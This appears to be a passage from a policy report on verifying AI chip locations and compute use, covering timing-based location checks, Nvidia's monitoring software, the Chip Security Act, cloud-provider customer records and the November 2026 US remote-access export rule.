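Koopmanschap and Barten also estimate an upper limit for the largest hidden cluster. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million H100e to the company that owns them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million, which would leave "on the order of a million" unaccounted for. A hidden cluster could then be no larger than about a million H100e.

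Chips count as traced when their owner is known, which assumes that the owner isn't hiding anything. Google's chips are traced in this sense, but outsiders don't know where all of them are. A company or government could build a secret cluster from chips that appear under its own name.

The figure of one million is also a judgement rather than a calculation. Epoch AI's range for chips smuggled into China goes up to 1.6 million H100e, which is more than the whole figure. An error in the world total as large as the double-counted Oracle chips would add or remove another million. China's total is especially uncertain. The paper uses 1.12 million, while ChinaTalk's estimate from demand goes up to 2.8 million. The ownership data dates from the end of 2025, and the world's stock has grown a great deal since then.

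For a single site, however, a million H100e is probably far too high a limit. A site that size would need about 830 megawatts of IT power with GB200s or 1,470 with Hoppers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts total power at about 1.3 times IT power, so the site would draw 1.1 to 1.9 gigawatts in total, as much as one to two million American homes. The largest data centre known to Epoch AI in June 2025 had 300,000 H100e. Someone would very likely have noticed a secret site more than three times that size.

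Many small sites are much easier to hide than a single large one. A million H100e would fill 100 sites of 10,000 each. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, probably an undercount, so the hidden sites could resemble many ordinary ones. The number of untraced chips therefore limits the total hidden computing power, and the limit for any one site is smaller because large buildings are easier to see.

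### Tracking chips or searching for buildings

Many small sites pose a threat only if they can train a model together, which Scher and Thiergart expect will be possible. In their example, one data centre with 100,000 H100s is replaced by 20 with 5,000 each. They think a government set on breaking a treaty could easily afford a 30% increase in cost. Each site would draw about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes and less than Koopmanschap and Barten's limit. Scher and Thiergart prefer to track chips mainly for this reason.

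Most data centres have nothing to do with AI, which accounted for less than 20% of data centres' electricity use in 2024. Inspectors who visited every large site would waste most of their time and would ask to enter some sites that run classified government networks. By contrast, fewer than 20 factories make AI chips.

The argument is convincing for chips that don't exist yet, but a register that starts at the factory can't locate the millions already sold. If the stock grows 2.6-fold a year and nobody retires any chips, those sold before tracking began will make up 38% of the total after one year and 15% after two. But their number stays the same, and a few thousand are enough for a forbidden training run. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore see the search for hidden sites as mainly a task for the start of a treaty, provided every new chip then goes to a monitored site.

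Tracking chips also needs the cooperation of the country that makes them. China could refuse to let anyone count Huawei's output, but satellites could still photograph Horinger. A register can also be wrong, as the non-working servers in the Supermicro case showed. If a country declared 50,000 H100e at a site whose cooling could support 200,000, inspectors would have a reason to visit.

Scher and Thiergart recommend monitoring both chips and data centres, and expect chips to be the more reliable target. That seems right for small clusters in a country that admits inspectors. If a country refuses inspectors, satellite images may be the only independent evidence, and they work best for sites of tens of megawatts or more.

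## Checking a chip's location from the chip itself

Satellite images can show roughly how many chips a building could run, but not whether a particular server sold to a Malaysian company is inside it. Dummies could fool a visitor who reads serial numbers, as in the alleged Supermicro scheme. A working chip is harder to fake, because recent AI chips hold a secret key that a dummy would lack. Once on a network, they can use that key to answer messages from a distant server.

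### Three ways to locate a chip

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), sorts the methods into three groups. In the simplest, the equipment finds its own position, usually by GPS, and reports it. GPS is accurate to between 3 and 100 metres, but its signals may not get through the walls of a data centre, and faking them is cheap.

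Another approach is to infer the chip's position from network information, such as its internet address or the wifi routers and phone masts within range. In a city this can be accurate to within 50 to 500 metres. But owners can manipulate much of this information, and detecting routers or masts would usually require adding an antenna to the chip.

Timing is far less precise, with errors of about 10 to 1,000 km. IAPS still prefers it for export controls, because an owner can easily misstate a position but can't make a signal travel faster than light.

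### How a timing check works

A timing check needs a landmark, a trusted server at a known place. As *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains, the landmark sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs its reply with a private key that no other chip has, and the landmark checks the signature and measures the delay. If every challenge is a new random number, the owner can't prepare the reply in advance.

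The delay puts an upper limit on the distance:

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

The division by two is there because the signal travels out and back. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200,000 km per second, so for a round trip of 10 milliseconds:

200,000 km/s × 0.010 s ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

The chip is then at most 1,000 km from the landmark. It is probably much closer, because cables take indirect routes, network equipment delays messages, and signing takes time. Each landmark adds another circle, and the chip must lie where all the circles overlap.

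Circles drawn this way are often too large to be useful. A later, unsigned document with the same title as the IAPS report, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, proposes shrinking them by calibration. The landmarks first exchange messages with one another to measure how far a signal actually travels in a given time. A curve that lies above about 95% of the measured distances then replaces the theoretical limit. Each landmark contacts the chip about 20 times and keeps only the fastest reply, since congestion can only add delay.

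The smaller circles are no longer certain to contain the chip. If each has a 5% chance of missing it, and the errors of five landmarks are independent, the chance that at least one circle is wrong is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. The document therefore recommends using a calculation that tolerates a few bad landmarks and flagging a chip only after suspicious readings over hours or days.

### Which side of a border

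An owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but can't make it seem nearer, because no signal travels faster than light. A quick reply therefore proves that the chip is close to the landmark. A slow reply is only weak evidence that the chip is far away, since the network may be busy or the owner may be adding delay on purpose.

The check is good at confirming that a chip is in a permitted country but poor at showing that it is in a forbidden one. For example, the nearest part of China to a landmark in Kuala Lumpur is the island of Hainan, about 1,900 km away, so a reply from there takes at least 19 milliseconds. A chip that replies in 3 milliseconds must be within 300 km, so this one landmark is enough to rule out China, though the chip could be across the strait in Indonesia.

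Checking a chip's location is much harder in Taiwan. The Chinese mainland is less than 200 km from Taipei, so a chip that replies in 2 milliseconds could be on the mainland. The unsigned document recommends placing landmarks especially densely near such borders.

Deliberately delaying a chip's reply would produce a suspiciously wide range of possible locations, perhaps the whole globe, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025). But a bad connection also widens the range, and a chip that never replies could be smuggled, broken or switched off. The check works only if the rules require the owner to produce a quick reply by a deadline, and require an inspection if none arrives.

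The result is also only as trustworthy as the key and the landmarks. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access to a chip might extract its key. An attacker might also take over a landmark, or use unusually direct network links, which can carry signals faster than a calibrated curve predicts. IAPS thinks a register of where each chip should be would make large-scale cheating impractical for most groups other than governments. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, argue that a check needn't be impossible to evade as long as evading it is expensive. That standard is reasonable for dealers who want a quick profit, but less reassuring for a treaty, where the cheat might be a state.

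### What tests have measured

Nobody has published a large trial of timing checks on AI chips. Avellar and Grunewald call the existing prototype for Nvidia's H100 "rudimentary". Most accuracy figures come from tests on ordinary internet servers. The unsigned document cites one study that located machines in Europe to within 100 km using 80 landmarks, and another that achieved similar precision in the United States using 450.

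*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) reports the most detailed results for AI chips, from a small experiment in June 2026. The researchers rented five Nvidia processors from cloud providers and tried to confirm where some of them were. They used RIPE Atlas, a public network of measuring devices with registered positions, as landmarks.

| Machine | Landmarks that responded | Limit set by the nearest useful landmark | Agreement with the declared site |
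|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | 169 | 79 km | Within 44 km |
| V100 | 167 | 298 km | Within 270 km |

The nearest landmark to the B200 got its reply in 0.79 milliseconds, which the formula converts to 79 km. Both tests rejected all 11 decoy locations. The V100 result was coarser because its nearest honest landmark was farther away. An error of 270 km hardly matters for telling Malaysia from China, but it is too large to tell which side of the Taiwan Strait a chip is on.

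With only 30 landmarks, the method did much worse. For a machine in Sofia, the tightest circle had a radius of 3,168 km, which ruled out New York and Mumbai but not Reykjavik.

The B200 test also shows how a bad landmark can mislead. One of the 169 landmark devices reported a delay too short to be physically possible from its registered position, almost certainly because the registration was wrong. If accepted, the measurement would have ruled out the chip's true location. Alpay and Alpay discarded it because it contradicted the other 168, but such an error would be much harder to identify with only three good landmarks for comparison.

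These results are encouraging, but the hosts had no reason to cheat, and the declared sites were the providers' own claims. The experiment also identified each chip by tiny differences in how quickly its parts reach memory, rather than by the manufacturer's keys, which tenants can't use on many rented chips. This fingerprint distinguished an RTX 5090 from an RTX PRO 6000 with 100% accuracy. Both are Blackwell chips, but they are different models, and the test that matters for catching a substitution is telling apart two chips of the same model. Tee and Happel report up to 100% accuracy at recognising chips by their fingerprints, again only in small tests.

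A convincing trial would cover thousands of chips in many countries. The organisers would secretly move some of them and pay skilled people to disguise the location of others, then publish how many of these chips they caught and how many honest owners they wrongly flagged.

### Nvidia's monitoring software

Nvidia has a product that could supply data on that scale. According to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*, the company was working in December 2025 on optional software that would estimate a chip's location from delays in its communication with Nvidia's servers. The resulting service, Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026 at no charge.

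The customer installs a program on each server, which collects data on power, temperature and faults and sends it to Nvidia's cloud service. The program can't change the server's settings or switch a chip off. Daily checks, signed with a key on the chip, confirm that each processor is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its configuration. Nvidia says these signed checks work on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips. The service also monitors Hopper chips, including the H100 and H200, but without the signed checks. In its technical description, Nvidia doesn't explain how the service works out a chip's location, and it has published no accuracy figures.

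An optional tool is weak against smuggling because operators can decline to take part, as Jacobs points out in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*. Nvidia has since made declining harder. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, it first told cloud companies in the region that they must enrol to become official partners, who get preferred access to scarce chips. On 30 November 2026, with its chief executive about to face questions in Congress, Nvidia announced that all neoclouds outside the United States would have to use the software.

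TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software will let Nvidia verify the identity and location of chips during inspections by BIS, the US export control agency. Nvidia also plans its own physical checks after delivery. It hasn't disclosed any penalties, and TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that Nvidia hasn't given a timetable either.

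Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips, equal to about 1.4% of the 7 million Hoppers and Blackwells that Nvidia had shipped outside China by October 2025. The new rule should raise that share considerably, but it applies to neoclouds, so it doesn't cover a trading company that buys servers only to resell them.

### Chips that can't answer

A chip in a crate has no power and can't sign anything. Avellar and Grunewald note that a timing check therefore can't detect diversion between export and installation, when much of the known smuggling took place. A register could help by listing chips that a customer received but never connected. Some of those would have an innocent explanation, as Megaspeed's uncatalogued chips may.

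For such cases, Avellar and Grunewald suggest asking the owner to send back particular chips, chosen at random by serial number. The owner would have 24 to 48 hours to ship them to a nearby American embassy or trade office, too little time to retrieve them quietly from China. Suppose 5% of a customer's 10,000 chips have gone missing. The chance that a random request for 60 includes at least one of them is:

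1 − 0.95⁶⁰ = 95%

The burden on the owner would be modest. Staff at an American supercomputing centre replaced about 0.45% of its 1,056 Nvidia chips a year because of faults. At that rate, the owner of 10,000 chips already has to replace about 45 a year. The embassies would need secure storage and people who can spot a counterfeit, so the scheme would probably have to begin in a few high-risk countries.

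Inspectors can also visit, at a much higher cost. Timing checks are more cost-effective than physical inspections, and the best system would combine them with a small number of visits, according to *export controls*, a page of research summaries from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Avellar and Grunewald estimate that a timing system would cost under $1 million for the software on the chips and $2.5 to $12.5 million a year for landmarks. The annual cost would be less than the December price of four B300 servers on China's grey market, but well above IAPS's earlier estimate of under $1 million for the whole system for several years.

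### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require some form of location check. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and a bipartisan group introduced a companion bill in the House within days. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, the Act covers products in export categories 3A090 and 4A090, which include advanced AI chips and the computers that contain them.

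Under the Chip Security Act, the Commerce Department would have to require a security mechanism that allows location verification on covered chips before anyone exports them, re-exports them, or transfers them within a foreign country. The rules on re-exports and transfers could cover second-hand sales of chips that are already abroad. Companies would also have to report credible information that a chip has gone to a forbidden place or user. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that the department would also have to study additional safeguards.

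The bill doesn't prescribe timing measurements. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a July draft, would also have accepted regular on-site audits, or certificates from American companies that continuously control their chips. The original text, in the Office of Rep. Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* (2025), gave the department 180 days to impose the requirement, and an amendment posted by the House Rules Committee (2025) in August gave it a year.

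The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the bill would cost the government about $12 million through 2031.

By November, the Senate had put the Act into its version of the annual defence bill, together with two other measures on chip exports. The Trump administration had discussed the three measures with lawmakers without endorsing them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). In early December, the sponsors obtained the last committee chairman's consent that they needed to include all three in the final package, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Both chambers still had to pass the package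 and the president had to sign it before the Act became law, though Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

Eastland describes the requirement as a mechanism for "location tracking or inventory monitoring". If the final text keeps that choice, a company might be able to comply through audits alone, so the Act might not produce any timing measurements.

### The dispute over the Act

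The chip industry's main objection is that the technology isn't ready. In July 2025, the Semiconductor Industry Association and other trade groups asked Congress for a full study of technical feasibility before imposing requirements, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Critics of the original 180-day deadline argued that major changes to a chip's design take two to three years. In March 2026 the association, which includes Nvidia, again called the requirements untested and possibly unworkable.

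Supporters reply that the necessary key is already in the chips, so the change is mostly a software update. Nvidia's conduct supports them. In 2025 it acknowledged that sending limited location data would be technically feasible, and it now requires foreign neoclouds to install software that sends it. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that the company could comply. Foster says they never put this in writing, and Nvidia hasn't confirmed his account.

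The two sides are partly arguing about different things. There is clearly software that can locate a willing customer's chips, but the industry is right that it hasn't been proven to work on a customer who is trying to deceive it.

Nvidia has also argued that chip diversion is too small a problem to justify location checks. In October 2026 it said the diversion uncovered by officials and journalists was insignificant compared with the computing power China already has. ChinaTalk's central estimates put smuggled chips at about 16% of the computing power available to Chinese companies, which is hard to call insignificant, though the figure is very uncertain.

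Security critics compare the proposal to the Clipper Chip, a device the US government promoted in the 1990s to give itself access to encrypted communications. China's internet regulator has questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors. Nvidia answered that its chips have no backdoors or kill switches and that adding either would be a bad idea.

Supporters say the comparison is wrong because a timing check reveals only a rough location and nothing about the data on the chip. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a campaign group that backs the Act, adds that companies would hold the location records and notify the government only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. It also notes that operators already track each chip's power use, which can reveal when a company is training a model. This is a strong reply on privacy, because ordinary monitoring software collects far more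 than a timing check would.

Supporters have a weaker reply to concerns about remote control. Some mention that iPhones also report their location, but Apple's customers can disable a stolen phone remotely, which is the power critics fear. The Act wouldn't allow anyone to switch a chip off. However, IAPS discusses disabling or slowing chips whose location nobody can verify. Foster also plans a stricter bill next year that would require a chip to confirm its operating licence before connecting. Foreign buyers therefore have some reason to expect location checks to lead to a kill switch.

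The industry's commercial objection is that buyers who distrust tracked chips might turn to Huawei, costing American companies sales. AI Frontiers argues the opposite, that reliable checks could make Washington more willing to approve exports to countries with a high risk of smuggling. Nobody has measured either effect. Most buyers have little choice while Nvidia can sell everything it makes and Huawei has far fewer chips to offer, so the objection will matter more if the shortage ends.

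A further difficulty is that somebody has to act on the alerts, false ones included, and BIS is short of staff.

### What a confirmed location leaves unknown

The check can't locate chips whose owners never install it, and Nvidia's signed checks don't cover the millions of Hoppers. Nvidia has explored support for older models, and the H100 prototype suggests that this is possible, but someone who already has smuggled H100s in Shenzhen has no reason to install the check. The system also doesn't cover Huawei's chips.

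Even a reliable reading that places a chip in China would not always prove a crime. Some H200s may be there under licence, so an investigator would have to check the chip's identity against the export records.

A location check doesn't show what a chip in a permitted country is being used for. The chip could be answering customers' questions, forecasting the weather or contributing to a training run that a treaty forbids. Nvidia's software records how busy a chip is and how much power it draws. These records might help to distinguish steady training from fluctuating customer demand, but they don't identify the model.

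Nor does the signed reply name the user, who may be renting the chip from another country.

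## Cloud providers' records of who rents what

A location check can show that a chip is in a Malaysian data centre, but the user's name is in the cloud provider's records. Providers already keep these records for billing and fraud detection, and Ansari rates them as usable for monitoring today.

### What a provider can see

A provider can hold all the records below without looking at a customer's code or data.

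| Record | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Name, owners and payment details | Who signed the contract | Whether the customer is renting for somebody else |
| Chip type and chip-hours | The most computing the customer could have done | What the chips computed |
| Network layout | Whether the chips could train one model together | Whether they did |
| Power draw and network traffic | How steadily the chips worked and how much they communicated | Whether the job was AI training or, say, a climate simulation |

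The bill alone sets an upper limit on a training run. Suppose a customer rents 5,000 H100s for 30 days, or 2.59 million seconds. At peak speed throughout, the chips could perform:

5,000 × (2 × 10^15) × (2.59 × 10^6) = 2.6 × 10^25 operations

At a more realistic 40% of peak, the total is just over 10^25, the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A customer with fewer than about 1,900 H100s could not have reached that threshold in a month even at full speed. The bill can therefore rule out small customers, but it can't show that a large customer trained anything, because 5,000 H100s might have been used all month to answer users' questions.

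The network layout helps to distinguish training from serving users. Chips that train a large model together constantly exchange results, so they need fast connections to one another. A company serving users can instead run many small groups of chips that don't communicate with each other. A customer who pays for 5,000 chips on one fast network is therefore probably training a large model.

Power use is another clue, since training tends to draw high, steady power for days or weeks, while the power used to serve a model's users rises and falls with demand. BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, drew an average of about 150 kilowatts during training. But financial modeling and molecular simulations can draw power in the same way, and Ansari found no published study of how often power-based detection raises false alarms.

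### Telling training from other work

Software can combine these signals. According to Ansari, classifiers trained on the MIT Supercloud Dataset, which holds job records from a shared research computer, recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. The classifiers' inputs included power consumption, network traffic, and how busy the processor cores and memory connections were. A RAND study that Ansari cites suggests also using the share of instructions that multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total, because AI work consists largely of such operations.

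These results come from cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically tested whether the classifiers still work when customers disguise what they are doing. A customer might pause training at irregular intervals or run pointless calculations alongside it. That would waste expensive chip time, but it might change the pattern enough to make the classifiers mislabel it. Accuracy also falls when a customer spreads training over several providers.

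Even 95% accuracy would produce many false alarms if large training runs are rare. Suppose 100 of a provider's 10,000 jobs are large training runs, and the software classifies both kinds of job correctly 95% of the time. It flags 95 of the real runs and 495 other jobs, so only 16% of its alarms are correct. These alarms could still help a provider choose which customers to question, but they would be a poor basis for cutting off anyone's service.

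Changes in how developers train models may make it harder to tell training apart from serving customers. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers and learns from their scores, so the chips spend much of their time generating text, as they do when serving customers.

### Proposals to identify large customers

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim argued that the US government should make cloud providers check the identity of customers who develop advanced AI, much as banks check account holders to prevent money laundering. Heim and a larger group of co-authors broadened the idea in 2024. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) summarises the broader proposal as one in which cloud companies would help to secure AI systems, keep records, verify what developers tell regulators, and enforce the rules.

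Under such a scheme, a provider would find out who owns and runs a large customer and what the customer wants the chips for. It would also add up the customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of a regulatory threshold, without seeing any code or data. At 40% of peak speed, 10^25 operations take about 3.5 million H100-hours. A customer renting 1,000 H100s would use half of that in about 72 days, which might trigger a first warning.

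The scheme suits customers who rent whole clusters. Companies that use somebody else's model over the internet send many small, often automated requests, and Ansari notes that nobody has worked out how to check identities for such requests.

The United States began to turn part of this into law. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI told the Commerce Department to propose identity checks on foreign customers of American cloud companies, and the department published a draft rule in January 2024. The draft would have required providers and their foreign resellers to verify each foreign customer's identity and ownership. It would also have required providers to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The department had not adopted the rule when President Trump revoked the order a year later. The order only started the process of writing identity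 checks, although Ansari describes it as having imposed them.

The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would let the Commerce Department require licences for remote use of controlled chips if it found a serious risk to national security or foreign policy, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026). The House has passed the bill, but the Senate hasn't. It isn't among the three chip measures that Eastland reports are due to join the annual defence package, and it will lapse unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

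Exporters have had a narrower duty to list users since January 2026, when BIS eased its policy on selling H200s to China. Policy Risk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached* explains that exporters seeking licences for these sales must give BIS a list of intended remote users in China, Russia and six other places. The requirement covers cloud services on chips sold to China under licence, but not a Chinese company renting chips in Malaysia or Japan.

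### How much computing power China rents

In December 2025, the Chinese technology group Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). That is $80,000 per chip, or about $3.04 an hour if the contract lasts three years. The chips have the computing power of roughly 34,000 H100s. US rules barred Tencent from buying B200s, but under the usual reading of the law at the time, it could rent them abroad.

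Tencent's deal was not unusual. The Carnegie Endowment reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, and that Chinese customers have reserved much of the region's planned capacity for five to seven years. It also counts at least 11 state-linked Chinese entities that sought restricted American technology through cloud services in other countries.

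*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, May 2026) estimates upper and lower limits for the total. The upper limit starts with the roughly 20 million H100e that Epoch AI estimates chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025. Subtracting sales to China and to companies that don't offer cloud services leaves about 16 million, and subtracting the chips that leading American AI developers use leaves 11 million. After adjusting for Epoch AI's unassigned "Other" category, King estimates that Chinese companies could in principle have rented about 9 million H100e.

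The deduction of 5 million for American developers looks reasonable. Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic add up to 4.5 million H100e at the end of 2025, and King also includes data centres that opened in the following months.

The 9 million is still a very generous upper limit, because cloud companies also need chips for their own products. Epoch AI's assumptions about how Google divides its computing power imply that search, advertising and other services outside DeepMind used about 740,000 H100e. Chips in the "Other" category may also belong to companies that bought them for their own use.

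King's lower limit, 670,000 H100e, comes from press reports of Chinese companies renting American chips. King thinks the true figure is probably close to this if the reports are accurate. The reports could overstate current use, since a company may sign a lease long before the building is ready. Journalists may also have missed some deals. ChinaTalk's estimate of about 1 million is similar, but it also started with known projects, so it does little to confirm King's.

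ChinaTalk suggests estimating China's rentals by subtracting the chips it owns from the chips it needs, but ChinaTalk's estimate of Chinese demand is too uncertain for this. If demand is 2.8 million H100e, China would be renting about 1 million abroad. The same data could imply demand of only 1.4 million, in which case China would not need to rent any, but the Tencent deal contradicts that conclusion.

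King's upper limit is 13 times the lower one, and even the lower one would increase China's computing power by more than 60%. Licences to buy H200s reportedly allow each Chinese customer at most 75,000 chips, but in May there was no cap on how many chips a customer could rent. The cloud companies could narrow King's range considerably by adding up their customers' bills. King knew of no provider that shared such a total with the public or the US government.

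### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised since 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, largely reverses that position for AI chips in foreign data centres.

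A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre abroad if it knows that the site provides, or will provide, a large amount of computing power to certain foreign companies. These companies, or their ultimate parents, have their headquarters in China, Macau or one of 21 other countries under American arms embargoes. "Knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes. BIS decides on applications case by case.

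The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100, that is about 2,000 × 8 = 16,000, so the threshold is:

12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 H100s

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the same figure, citing TechCrunch. At 40% of peak speed, 750 H100s would take just over six months to perform 10^25 operations. Tencent's contract in Japan is about 45 times the threshold. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the limit notably low, and adds that the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced, would have let companies export more than twice that amount as a low-volume order without a licence.

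#### Who has to apply

The licence requirement still applies after the chips are delivered. If a data centre in Thailand buys chips for local customers and later rents 1,000 H100s to a company in Beijing, the change of use counts as a transfer within Thailand, and the operator needs a licence even if it had no part in importing the chips. WilmerHale notes that there is no exception for foreign data centres run by American companies.

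Operators that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The applications could give BIS its first official list of foreign data centres that rent large clusters to Chinese companies, although operators that want to conceal their business may not apply.

Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil for any use, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States. This requirement applies because BIS considers diversion especially likely in these countries.

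#### What records the rule creates

National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes several kinds of record:

- **Customer checks.** Suppliers must obtain and keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including whether people or companies in the restricted countries own or control them.
- **Notices.** A supplier that ships without a licence must tell the recipient that serving restricted companies above the threshold later would require one.
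- **Monthly reports.** For American-owned recipients in the five countries, suppliers must report the parties and their parents, the destination, any further end users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date.
- **Exemption filings.** A supplier must notify BIS if it relies on the exemption for recommender systems, which choose products or videos to show to users.

If a data centre can't or won't provide enough information about its customers, the supplier must treat this as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping. This gives Nvidia's partners and server makers a commercial reason to demand customer lists that their buyers used to keep private.

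The rule doesn't give BIS a continuous record of who rents what. Suppliers keep the files on customer checks, so an investigator has to ask for them. The monthly reports cover chip deliveries, and neither the files nor the reports have to include chip-hours or the type of work. Malaysia may help fill part of this gap. Its trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reports.

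#### Doubts about the bureau's authority

BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers to regulate cloud services. It has now issued the rule without those powers, and WilmerHale considers it unclear whether existing law supports every part of the rule.

The bureau also says some of these rentals were already illegal. Since October 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to other countries "for" a company headquartered in China. The bureau now says this includes cases where the Chinese company is a data centre's main remote user, with more than half of its computing power, and urges companies that broke the requirement to report themselves. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) objects that the 2023 rule didn't expressly mention renting, and that companies reasonably believed it was allowed. In May,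 guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) had restated the licence requirement for chips supplied to Chinese-headquartered companies.

The dispute could affect the quality of the records. An operator that applies for a licence to keep serving a Chinese tenant may be revealing that it broke the earlier rule. Steptoe's *BIS Targets Data Center Remote Access* (2026) describes a particular risk for bare-metal rentals, where a customer gets whole servers to itself.

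### Customers that the records miss

A rental contract doesn't identify who uses the chips if the customer rents them out again. Suppose a Malaysian data centre leases 2,000 H100s to a reseller in Singapore, which rents them to a laboratory in Beijing. The data centre's files name only the reseller. The November rule covers this kind of indirect access. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule also covers a permitted customer who uses the chips to train or provide models for a restricted company. But Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that operators' existing contracts may not give them the information they need about their customers' customers.

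A customer can also split its order. A Chinese developer that rents 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected data centres gets 7,000 chips without exceeding the threshold at any of them. At the usual 40% of peak speed, the chips would together perform 10^25 operations in about three weeks, though training over long distances would probably be slower.

The rule does add up computing power across "linked data centers", meaning sites whose networks let them share work and data as one system. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises companies with several sites to check whether theirs qualify. Counting the sites together helps when one operator runs all ten. If they belong to ten different companies and the customer connects them with its own software, each company may be unaware of the other nine.

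Headquarters can be ambiguous too. A Beijing start-up might move its headquarters and parent company to Singapore while its researchers stay in China. It could then fall outside the wording of the licence requirement, although the customer checks should still reveal any Chinese owners.

Applying the exemption for recommender systems requires knowing what the chips are used for. ByteDance, whose video apps rely on recommendations, could lawfully rent a large cluster abroad without a licence if it used the cluster only to rank and suggest videos. To verify this, a provider would have to distinguish that work from training a language model, even though the customer might be trying to hide the difference. The classifiers described above have not been shown to do this.

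The licence requirement applies to exports and to transfers within foreign countries, so it doesn't appear to cover a Chinese company that rents chips inside the United States. Companies that use their own chips, whether bought or smuggled, leave no rental records.

Providers may also falsify their records, since large tenants are valuable. An inspector could compare the records with the hardware. A site with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If its records account for only 5.5 million, including idle time and repairs, the missing 1.7 million equal about 2,400 chips running all month. This check would expose rentals that a provider left out, but not those it recorded under a false name.

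### Privacy, trade secrets and combined reporting

Cloud customers have good reasons to keep even basic records private. A developer that goes from renting 20,000 chips to renting 100,000 has probably begun a major project, and a rival would like to know when. Some providers are rivals themselves. Google, for example, rents chips to Anthropic while developing competing models, so it already has some of this information. If providers reported these records to a government, the information could leak from there too.

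Supporters of customer checks can answer that a report needs only the customer's identity, the number and type of chips, and the dates, all of which the provider already has. A high threshold would also exempt most customers. This answer is fairly strong for a company renting thousands of chips, but weaker for people who use a finished model, because monitoring their individual requests could expose what they ask. Ansari considers the privacy problem more serious here than in training, and thinks the law is less developed than the technology.

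Providers could reduce the risk further by reporting only a combined total. To narrow King's range, Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and the larger neoclouds would each need to tell an auditor how many chip-hours they had sold to Chinese-headquartered companies, and the auditor would publish the sum. Publishing each provider's total would be less safe, because a provider with a single large Chinese customer would effectively disclose that customer's contract.

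However, totals don't show whether one customer has split an order among several providers. If four providers each report renting 400 H100s to Chinese companies, the total is 1,600, enough to perform 10^25 operations in three months. Either one laboratory or four unrelated start-ups could be renting those chips.

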